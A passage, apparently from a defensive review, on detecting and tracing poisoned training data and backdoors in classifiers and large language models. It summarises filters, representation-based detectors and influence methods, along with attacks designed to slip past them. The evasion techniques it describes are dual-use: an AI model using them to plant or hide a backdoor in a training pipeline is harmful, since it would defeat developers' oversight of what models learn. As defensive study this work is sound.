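Backdoor examples often have a low loss early in training because a trigger is easy to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the images. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the backdoor examples than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the backdoor examples was almost zero after two passes through the data.

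Deleting the examples with the lowest losses isn't enough to stop these attacks. Some backdoor examples keep a high loss and escape the filter, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 examples to work. If the developer waits too long, many clean examples also have a low loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning deals with these problems in three steps:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, training lowers an example's loss only while it is above 0.5. If it falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. This keeps the loss on clean examples from getting very low, but the loss on backdoor examples falls too fast to be held there.
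2. The developer sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 passes, training lowers the loss on the other 99% of examples and raises it on the 1%.

In the last step, the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The developer doesn't need to find every backdoor example, because unlearning the link using a few of them counteracts the rest.

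Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the defence, because Li and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped training images when testing it but not when training the undefended networks. They note that such changes hinder backdoors. Another defence, tested with the same changes, left an average attack success rate of 20.4%.

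The method was weaker against triggers that blend into the whole image. One such attack still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on traffic signs. An attack that combines features of several classes succeeded 30% of the time. With half of the training data poisoned, four attacks succeeded between 5% and 27% of the time, but with 70% poisoned, two of them succeeded more than 60% of the time. On data with no poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

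If only 0.1% of the examples are poisoned, at least nine in ten of those set aside must be clean, and the model will be trained to unlearn these clean examples too. The method also works better against a backdoor triggered by marker R than against an attack that discredits P. Honest records with P contradict the false labels, so the loss on the attacker's records doesn't fall unusually low. In the one-feature detector, it ends at 0.18, compared with 0.10 for ordinary benign files.

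### Outlier filters

Other filters discard examples that lie far from the rest of their labelled class. Steinhardt and colleagues studied two such filters. The sphere filter discards examples that are too far from the centre of their class in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

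These filters protected a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens well when they used the true class centres, but a real developer has to calculate the centres from data that may be poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the classifier was still safe when up to 5% of that data was poison. With 30%, the attacker could shift the centres enough to get much more harmful examples past the filters, and the error rose to 40%, compared with a calculated maximum of about 7% for any attack when the filters used the true centres.

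In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three discarded examples that had a high loss, did not fit the main directions of variation in the data, or were far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, respectively. With 3% poison, the attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

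The poisoned examples could pass the filters because the researchers planned them together. They placed the examples in tight clusters, so that each had close neighbours, and searched for the most harmful positions that the other filters would accept. They could also keep the losses low by first choosing the faulty model they wanted and then choosing examples that it would fit well.

Earlier attacks failed against these filters because they were designed without them in mind, so a filter that stops known attacks may still fail against an attacker who plans for it. Koh and colleagues assumed a very well-informed attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. But they set the attacker a harder task than discrediting P, since the attack had to raise the error on ordinary inputs.

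### Recent comparisons

RONI, the main version of the source test and the choice of k all rely on a trusted set. *SAGE* (2026) cites an experiment in which five similar defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. It also notes that methods that don't assume a trusted set tend to delete a lot of clean data.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared several methods on the label-only backdoor by Jha and colleagues, with 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped. They tested the neighbour check, confident learning, and a method that checks whether an image is closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. All three used image features from DINOv2, a public network trained without the CIFAR-10 labels. For each attack, they used every method to delete the same number of images, about 6% of the data, and then retrained the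 classifier.

The table gives results for two attacks, one that made the network classify trucks as deer and one that made it classify dogs as cats. The AUC measures how well a method's suspicion scores rank mislabelled images above clean ones.

| Method | AUC, dogs | Attack success, trucks | Attack success, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 8.6% | 53.6% |
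| Confident learning | 0.959 | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.2% | 25.7% |

On the dog images, the class-average method had the lowest AUC but gave the safest network. AUC covers the whole ranking, most of which is easy, while the developer deletes only the images at the top, where the class-average method put more of the mislabelled ones. Retraining a model on the data each filter leaves is therefore a better way to compare filters than relying on detection scores.

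To catch 90% of the false labels, filtering by loss had to delete 14,382 clean images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, compared with 69 and 2,082 for filtering by class averages. Unlike the other methods, loss filtering relied on a network trained on the poisoned labels, and that network had partly learned to fit them. The neighbour check had the same problem when Dey and Islam used that network's features instead of DINOv2's, and its AUC on the dog images fell to 0.546, little better than chance.

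Dey and Islam could also predict from clean data which relabellings would be hard to detect. They counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from most neighbours' labels. There were no such images for trucks relabelled as deer, but 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. About a quarter of the attacks also succeeded against the class-average method for two other pairs of classes, which had counts of 72 and 82.

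The class-average method lost its advantage when the attacker knew about it and chose labels to evade it. On the dog images, it then caught only 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour check caught 58.5%. Under the same limit on suspicion scores, an attacker could flip only 5 labels without being noticed by the neighbour check, compared with 579 for the class-average method.

Evading either method greatly weakened the attack. It succeeded 14% to 24% of the time after cleaning, and only 4 to 5 percentage points more often without cleaning. Most of the protection therefore came from restricting which labels the attacker could flip without detection. A more capable attacker might do better, since this one chose which images to mislabel but did not redesign the attack around the defence.

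## Finding poisoned examples from the model's internal representations

The poisoned network's own features were of little use for finding the poisoned examples in Dey and Islam's dog images, where the attacker had changed only labels. If the attacker also adds a trigger to the training examples, the network has to learn to detect it, and its internal representations may help identify the examples that contain it. Several defences therefore train a network on the suspect data so that it learns the backdoor, then use its representations to look for the poisoned examples.

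Suppose the attacker adds marker R to malicious programs and labels them benign. The network classifies both these files and truly benign files as benign, but for different reasons. The truly benign files have few signs of malice, whereas the attacker's files have many that R overrides. The two groups may therefore form separate clusters in the network's last layers despite sharing a label. Researchers call this the latent separability assumption.

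### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a method that doesn't need a trusted set:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the values in its last hidden layer for each training example.
2. Group the examples by label, and compress each example's values to ten numbers.
3. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from the examples to their nearest centre.
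4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the last step must determine whether the class is poisoned. The test that takes the least computation compares the clusters' sizes. When poison made up 15% of a class, the smaller cluster held about 15% of the examples. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for clusters that overlap. No clean class scored above 0.11, and seven of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.15. But a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

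The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network mostly gives correctly labelled examples the same labels, but assigns most poisoned examples to the class they came from. For the handwritten digits 0 to 4, it assigned 90% to 98% of the removed cluster to the original class. The developer can then correct the labels and continue training, which took 14 passes through the data instead of the 80 needed to retrain from scratch.

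With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the network's internal representations put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues tested classes with 10% to 33% poison. The share is much smaller in the malware example, where the attacker's 1,000 records are 1.1% of those labelled benign.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the honest examples in the direction where they vary most. If they follow a bell curve, splitting them down the middle lowers the average squared distance by 0.64σ². Isolating a share ε of poison at distance d lowers it by ε(1 − ε)d². K-means will therefore tend to isolate the poison only if

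d > 0.8σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

At 10% poison, this distance is 2.7σ. At 1.1%, it is 7.7σ, and below that k-means is likely to split the honest files instead.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine one label at a time, but they give each example a score. They subtract the class average, r̄, from each representation, rᵢ. They then find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

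τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples from every class and retrains the network from scratch. The number removed per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects.

Suppose a class has ten examples, each represented by two numbers. The eight clean examples are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two poisoned ones are both at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). After centring, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 12 and the squares of the second add up to 46, so v points along the second coordinate. Each poisoned example scores 16, and no clean example scores more than 4.

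Now suppose there are ten copies of each honest example and still only two poisoned ones. The sums become 120 and about 109, so v points along the first coordinate. The poisoned examples score 0, the lowest possible score, so the filter deletes honest ones instead.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the honest and poisoned averages, μ_D and μ_W, are far enough apart:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

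Here ε is the poisoned share within the label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the condition holds, there is a threshold with less than a share ε of the honest examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it. The condition requires the two groups' averages to be 11σ apart with 5% poison, about 24σ with 1%, and about 77σ with 0.1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant is loose, so the method can work at shorter distances. The required distance still grows with 1/√ε, as it did for k-means.

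In experiments on CIFAR-10, they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger (about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set) to a class of 5,000. Adding planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In most of the 16 main runs, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but that backdoor had worked only 74% of the time before filtering. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

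The filter also deletes many unpoisoned examples. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are unpoisoned. This did little harm on CIFAR-10. In the malware example, the same rule would delete 1,500 records from each label, including 15% of the malware and possibly the 200 unpoisoned records with P.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, makes the spectral signature easier to find when there is little poison. It first whitens the representations, rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction and their natural variation no longer hides the poison.

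In the class of 82 examples above, the honest examples have a variance of 1.5 in the first coordinate and 0.75 in the second. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation among the honest examples makes the second coordinate the direction of greatest variation. The poisoned examples then score about 32 and the honest ones less than 2.

The developer doesn't know which examples are clean. If the developer calculates the variances from all 82, whitening makes the variance equal in the two directions and hides the poisoned examples. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimation, which limits how far a small group of outliers can shift the estimate.

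SPECTRE's results vary by data set. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison well on photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles.

### When poison and honest data don't separate

Correctly labelled examples with the same label can also form clusters. Benign software includes games, drivers and installers, which may differ more from one another than the poison differs from any of them. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and their filter still removed all the poison. Chen and colleagues had similar success after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. They suggest that a network doesn't learn to distinguish subgroups when its labels don't require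 it to.

That explanation applies less well to a network that has already learned such distinctions in earlier training. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on poisoned data. The representations of clean and poisoned examples overlapped more than in networks trained from scratch. When only the last layer was retrained, spectral signatures caught 11.6% of the images with a faint trigger, even though a fifth of the data was poisoned.

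Images with subtle triggers can also be hard to separate from clean ones by their representations, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports for a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. The silhouette scores of clean sets and sets with triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. Filters for unusual representations also did little against subgroup attacks or the mislabelled near-copies of malware that Yang, Wang and colleagues created.

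An attacker can also deliberately prevent separation. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) considered two reasons why poisoned examples usually separate from clean ones. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else, or it may learn the trigger as a separate rule unrelated to the ordinary features. Their attacks counter both by including some examples that contain the trigger but keep their true labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with other features. They also vary the trigger, which scatters the poisoned examples. The attacks still succeeded often and hardly reduced clean accuracy. Latent separability is thus one of the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues argue an informed attacker can violate.

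### Confusion training

Developers can use their control of training to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, do this with confusion training. They start with a network trained on the poisoned data and train it further on two batches at a time. One batch comes from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from 2,000 trusted images, which they label wrongly at random and give 19 times as much weight. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorise them.

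This training destroys the link between ordinary features and labels, but not the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, because the trusted images don't contain the trigger. The network then misclassifies most clean examples but still gives poisoned examples the attacker's labels, so the method flags the examples whose labels the network still predicts. The full procedure repeats this six times, each time on a smaller set of the most suspicious examples, and searches only classes that seem to contain two groups. It takes about twice as long as spectral signatures.

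The table shows how much of the poison each method caught on CIFAR-10 when 0.3% of the images, or 150, were poisoned. The researchers gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true poisoned share, which a real developer wouldn't know.

| Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint pattern over the image | 65.6% | 91.8% | 100% | 100% |
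| Works on one class only | 0% | 25.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Patches designed to avoid separation | 0% | 1.1% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| Faint pattern designed to avoid separation | 0% | 51.6% | 90.2% | 96.2% |

SPECTRE caught none of the poison from the last three attacks on a traffic-sign dataset, while spectral signatures caught between 43% and 99% of it. The researchers had SPECTRE remove examples only from the half of the classes that looked most suspicious, so it probably skipped the attacked class. Confusion training caught at least 94% of the poison.

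For the small patch, confusion training also flagged about 1% of the clean images, so only about a quarter of the images it flagged were poisoned. Deleting all the flagged images was still worthwhile, because retrained networks had an attack success rate of at most 3.7% across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and a clean accuracy of at least 92.4%. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, the method flagged up to 21% of the clean data, but accuracy stayed above 91%.

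Qi and colleagues also tested confusion training on EMBER, a malware detection dataset, using the clean-label backdoors of Severi and colleagues with 1% poison. It caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned files and reduced the attack success rate from as much as 84% to zero. It also flagged 3% of the clean files, or about 18,000. When the dataset contained no poison, it flagged 4%.

They did not test an attack like the one on P, and one of their shortcuts could be harmful there. To avoid labelling the trusted examples by hand, they have the poisoned network label them and then replace each label with a different one. This is safe for a backdoor, because the network still classifies examples without the trigger correctly. But a detector that ignores P would label a trusted malicious program with P "benign" if no other feature marked it as malicious. With only two classes, the replacement label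 would be "malicious", which is correct. Confusion training would then teach the network that P means malicious, and might flag the honest records with P instead of the attacker's. A developer who worries about such an attack should check the trusted labels by hand.

### ASSET

Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, uses a trusted set of 1,000 clean, unlabelled examples and alternates between two training steps. The first pushes the network towards giving every class the same score on the trusted examples. The second raises the network's loss on the suspect data. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean examples, but only the second affects poisoned examples, so their loss ends up high.

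When very little of the data is poisoned, the second step acts almost entirely on clean examples and the cancellation fails. ASSET therefore trains a small network on the poisoned model's features to pick out the most suspicious examples in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. To set the final threshold, it fits a bell curve to the half of the data with the lowest loss and flags examples that fall far outside it. This works only if less than half of the data is poisoned, but the developer doesn't need to estimate the share.

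On seven attacks against networks trained from scratch, ASSET caught an average of 95.8% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. Confusion training caught 83.5%, SPECTRE 68.2%, spectral signatures 51.9% and activation clustering 48.9%. ASSET's advantage was larger in self-supervised learning, where a network learns representations from unlabelled images. In that setting ASSET caught 95%, while no other method averaged more than 26%.

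Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist if poisoned inputs never occur naturally. Malware with R meets that condition, but the attack on P doesn't because it uses ordinary malware.

### Results at very low poisoned shares

Pan and colleagues also tested 25 poisoned images, 0.05% of the training set. The table gives the number each method left behind.

| Method | Small patch | Faint pattern |
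|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 22 | 25 |
| Spectral signatures | 25 | 25 |
| SPECTRE | 23 | 25 |
| Confusion training | 1 | 2 |
| ASSET | 0 | 4 |

The methods that act only after separation appears found almost no poisoned images. This may matter little for these two triggers, because the researchers count a defence as failed only if it leaves more than 30 poisoned images, and removing none would also have counted as a success.

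Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a trigger optimised to resemble the natural features of the target class. With 25 poisoned images, it succeeded 99.7% of the time. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and confusion training missed all 25. Confusion training probably failed because destroying the class's natural features also destroyed the trigger. ASSET caught 23 of the poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell to 9.7%. But ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images, so only about one in eight of the images it flagged was poisoned.

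*RPP* (2026) found a similar rate for ASSET on Narcissus, 92.1%, but much weaker results on some other attacks. On Sleeper Agent, another clean-label attack, ASSET caught 52.9% of the poison and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the clean images, compared with 96.6% and 0.4% in Pan and colleagues' own test. The developer of a defence usually has more practice in tuning it than anyone else, so independent tests like *RPP*'s are a better guide to what other developers can expect.

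Testing with a larger share of poisoned examples can make detection look easier than it is. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) examined methods that judge whether a whole model has a backdoor. It attributes the low detection rates it reports to its deliberately low poisoned share, and notes that the papers introducing those methods used much higher shares.

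Detectors can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. When half of the data was poisoned, confusion training removed none of the 25,000 poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied captioned images, which have no classes to search one by one, so it compared each example with its nearest neighbours instead. One measure gave poisoned examples high scores when they were rare, but at a share of 10% it ranked all of them below the clean ones, so deleting the examples with the highest scores would have removed only clean data.

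The best recent results come from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. For each suspect example, their method finds the mixture of trusted examples from the same class that most resembles it, then subtracts that mixture from the example's representation to remove much of the natural variation. It then looks for a class in which many of the remainders point the same way. With 30 trusted images per class, it caught on average more than 99.5% of the poison in each of three image data sets and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean images. It did better than eight other detectors, including SPECTRE and confusion training.

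Most of these tests used shares of 1% or 5%, and they assume that the attacker targets a single class. If the method kept the same rates at a share of 0.1%, as few as one in 20 flagged examples might be poisoned. It might also catch a smaller proportion of the poisoned examples, because fewer of them would share the direction it uses to detect them.

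## Tracing a known failure back to training examples

Suppose a customer reports that the malware detector let through a malicious program containing P. The developer can now ask which of the 101,000 training records caused this mistake, instead of looking for records that seem suspicious in general. The developer can test the answer by retraining the detector without those records and checking whether it still makes the mistake. But retraining without each record in turn would take far too long, so most methods estimate what retraining would do.

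### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on one input would change if the developer removed a training example and retrained. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. The estimate is

change in loss ≈ g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and g_test is the gradient for the misclassified input with its true label. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change, and its inverse converts g_train into an estimate of how the parameters would move if the example were removed. If the result is negative, removing the example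 should make the mistake less likely.

In the one-feature detector, each of the 1,210 records with P adds p(1 − p) to H, where p is the 16.5% probability of malice, so H is about 167. The gradient for the missed program is 0.165 − 1 = −0.835. Two training records then compare as follows:

- One of the attacker's records, labelled benign, has a gradient of 0.165. Removing it changes the loss by about (−0.835 × 0.165)/167 = −0.0008.
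- An honest malicious record has a gradient of −0.835. Removing it changes the loss by about (−0.835 × −0.835)/167 = +0.0042.

Retraining without each record in turn gives the same figures to four decimal places. The only records with a negative result are the attacker's 1,000 and the ten benign programs that happen to contain P, which this detector can't distinguish from the attacker's files.

Koh and Liang tried the method on a similar problem where a few training examples determined a model's predictions for a rare group. They trained logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of the four who remained had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weight on the feature for being a child didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features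 had larger weights. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient influenced the result for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating H⁻¹g_test once for each failure, then multiplying the result by each training gradient.

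### Errors in deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a neural network. It can still work in small networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss in a network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates were often wrong in very deep and wide networks, and that their accuracy also depended on regularisation and the choice of test input. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes the reason for this fragility as unclear and examines whether the usual ways of validating the estimates are sound.

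The harm from poisoning comes from many examples together, and adding up their individual influence estimates can understate their combined effect. In the one-feature detector, the summed estimates for the attacker's 1,000 records predict that removing them all would lower the loss on the missed program from 1.80 to 0.97, which corresponds to a 38% probability that the program is malicious. Retraining without them gives a loss of 0.05 and a probability of 95.2%. The formula is a straight-line approximation, and removing 1,000 records moves the parameters too far for it to be accurate. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term for such cases, which brought the estimates for groups closer to the true values in linear models.

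### Renormalised influence

Influence estimates also tend to be low for examples that the model fits well. The correctly labelled malicious record above has five times the influence of the attacker's record because the poisoned detector fits it badly, which makes its gradient large. A backdoor makes this problem worse because the poisoned examples reinforce one another until the loss on each is close to zero.

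Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested four standard influence estimators on a deliberately easy case in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane. Networks trained without the 150 images were close to guessing on zeros, so the added images were clearly the cause. Yet none of the four estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential training examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

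Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length, which keeps its direction and discards its size. The most successful version, called GAS, also avoids the Hessian. It uses copies of the model saved during training:

score = Σ ηₜ cos(g_train, g_test), summed over the saved copies t

The learning rate at each point is ηₜ. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The gradient g_test uses the wrong label the model gave, so a high score means the training example supported the mistake. Early copies of the model help because they have not yet fitted the poisoned examples.

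Hammoudeh and Lowd repair a model by removing the examples with unusually high scores, retraining, and repeating until the mistake disappears. The table gives average results for GAS on four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image recognition | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
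| Poisoned text for judging sentiment | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label attack on one image | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

In the text attack, the method removed nearly all of the 50 poisoned examples and only about 13 of the 67,349 clean ones. Few filters that work without a known failure do nearly as well when so little of the data is poisoned. The procedure runs until the attack fails on the chosen input, so results on other inputs with the same trigger are better evidence that it works. Tracing a single failure reduced the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7% and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

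The scores can also help find the attacker's target. An ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones, while a target has an unusual number of strong ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked a set of inputs by how far their highest scores stood out. This identified the targets almost perfectly in three of the four attacks. In the clean-label image attack, the target's average rank was better than 1.25.

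They then redesigned the image attack to keep its influence scores low. The target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28, and the attack became less successful. They expect the method to work less well if an attack needs only a few examples, if poison makes up about 10% of the data, or if an attacker can make the poison no more influential than clean examples.

### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, look for a responsible group from the start instead of scoring examples one by one. Their procedure has four steps:

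1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer would change if the model had to give every class the same probability on that example. Examples with similar results affect the model in similar ways.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters based on these results.
3. Make the model unlearn each cluster in turn, by training it briefly to give equal probabilities on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest. If the model is still at least as confident in the observed mistake, the mistake doesn't depend on that cluster, so set the cluster aside.
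4. Divide what is left and repeat, until no more data can be set aside. The remaining examples are the suspected poison.

The test in the third step clearly distinguishes poisoned clusters from clean ones. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09 before unlearning. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when the model unlearned a poisoned one.

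The procedure had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8% across nine combinations of attack and data set. The table compares it with spectral signatures on three backdoors, listing precision before recall.

| Backdoor | Spectral signatures | Poison Forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Real glasses, face recognition | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
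| Clean-label, EMBER malware | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |

The malware search covered 600,000 files and took 58 minutes on one graphics processor. Ordinary influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, and on ImageNet they were still running after 15 days on four processors. But the attacks that used wrong labels poisoned 10% of the training data, so it's unclear from these results how well the method would work if only 0.1% were mislabelled.

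None of the tests involved a subgroup attack like the one on P, but the unlearning test should in principle work on one. For a program with P, the one-feature detector's loss on the wrong answer "benign" is 0.18. Unlearning half of the attacker's records would raise the loss to 0.33, so the procedure would not clear them, even though leaving those 500 records out of training wouldn't change the detector's answer. Unlearning the 200 correctly labelled malicious records would lower the loss, so the procedure would correctly clear them.

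Shan and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. Moving the poison closer to clean data reduced precision and recall by less than four points, and the attack stopped working before the method did. More worryingly, an attacker could design a failure that implicates an innocent supplier. The researchers therefore want a person to confirm any accusation, and they note that identifying a supplier requires reliable records of where the data came from.

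Later work has extended the approach. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace poisoned training data from as little as one affected input. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces failures to participants in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Large language models

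For language models, researchers call this work training-data attribution. The most demanding part is calculating and storing a gradient for every training example. According to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), one uncompressed gradient takes 62.4 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. The paper's method compresses it to about 116 kilobytes, in a quarter of a second per example on one processor.

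Once the gradients are stored, tracing each new failure takes little time. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) cut the time to answer 1,000 queries about 233,000 training examples from 211 seconds to 7, mostly by shrinking the files the computer has to load. They also applied their method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

Pretraining datasets are much larger. One with 10 trillion tokens might contain six billion documents. If each document took a quarter of a second to process and needed 116 kilobytes of storage, the full dataset would take one processor about 47 years, or a thousand processors 17 days, and would need roughly 700 terabytes. A leading developer could afford that, but the largest of these demonstrations covered less than a thousandth as many examples.

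It is less clear whether the estimates find the right examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoor examples that made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then traced the resulting failures with seven methods based on parameter gradients. Of the 100 examples each method ranked highest, at most 10% were planted, which is not much better than chance.

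Almost all of the top 100 examples ranked by their own method were planted. The method compares the failure with each training example by the model's representation of the prompt and by the change in representation that would make the response more likely. The test suits this method because the planted prompts all resemble the failing one and lead to the same kind of response. A method could do well on it by finding similar text, whether or not that text caused the failure. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested attribution methods on unsafe training data mixed with safe examples that looked similar, and found that the methods performed substantially worse.

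Gradient methods can also perform better when combined with a second step. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used one of the methods that had performed near chance, then checked how the highest-ranked examples behaved. In text-summarisation models with 10% poison, this combination had a precision above 88% and a recall above 86%.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming, so the failure looks nothing like its cause. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of such answers with those of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The AUC for separating the two sets was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. The method was fast, processing 939,343 examples of another data set in about an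 hour on eight processors.

### Failures that depend on clean data

Some failures depend on more than one group of examples. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to plant a German-language backdoor, which needed both the poisoned lists and the clean ones. A method for finding the data a failure depends on could therefore identify 100,000 clean lists along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. They conclude that examining training examples individually is not enough to reliably infer what a model learns.

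### Failures nobody has seen

All these methods need an example of the failure, or at least a set of inputs that includes one. The attack on P will probably produce one, because ordinary malware contains P and customers will eventually notice that the detector misses it. A backdoor may not produce a failure until the attacker uses it, and developers can't count on provoking one themselves. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of recovering hidden triggers on roughly 800 backdoored language models, and no method reliably exposed every backdoor.

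After an attack, the failure can be traced only if someone recognises the model's answer as wrong and still has the exact input. Shan and colleagues' procedure also requires the model and its full training data. Kaspersky's experiment set the trigger date a year ahead, so the developer would have had to keep the model and data for a year before there was any failure to trace.

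## Training methods that limit what a few examples can do

A developer can train a model so that a small number of poisoned examples can't change its answers, even if nobody finds them. Some training methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that no set of up to *k* poisoned examples can change a given prediction, so the developer doesn't have to guess how the attacker works. The certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct, because a model can make mistakes without any poisoned data.

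### Voting among separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by dividing up the training data:

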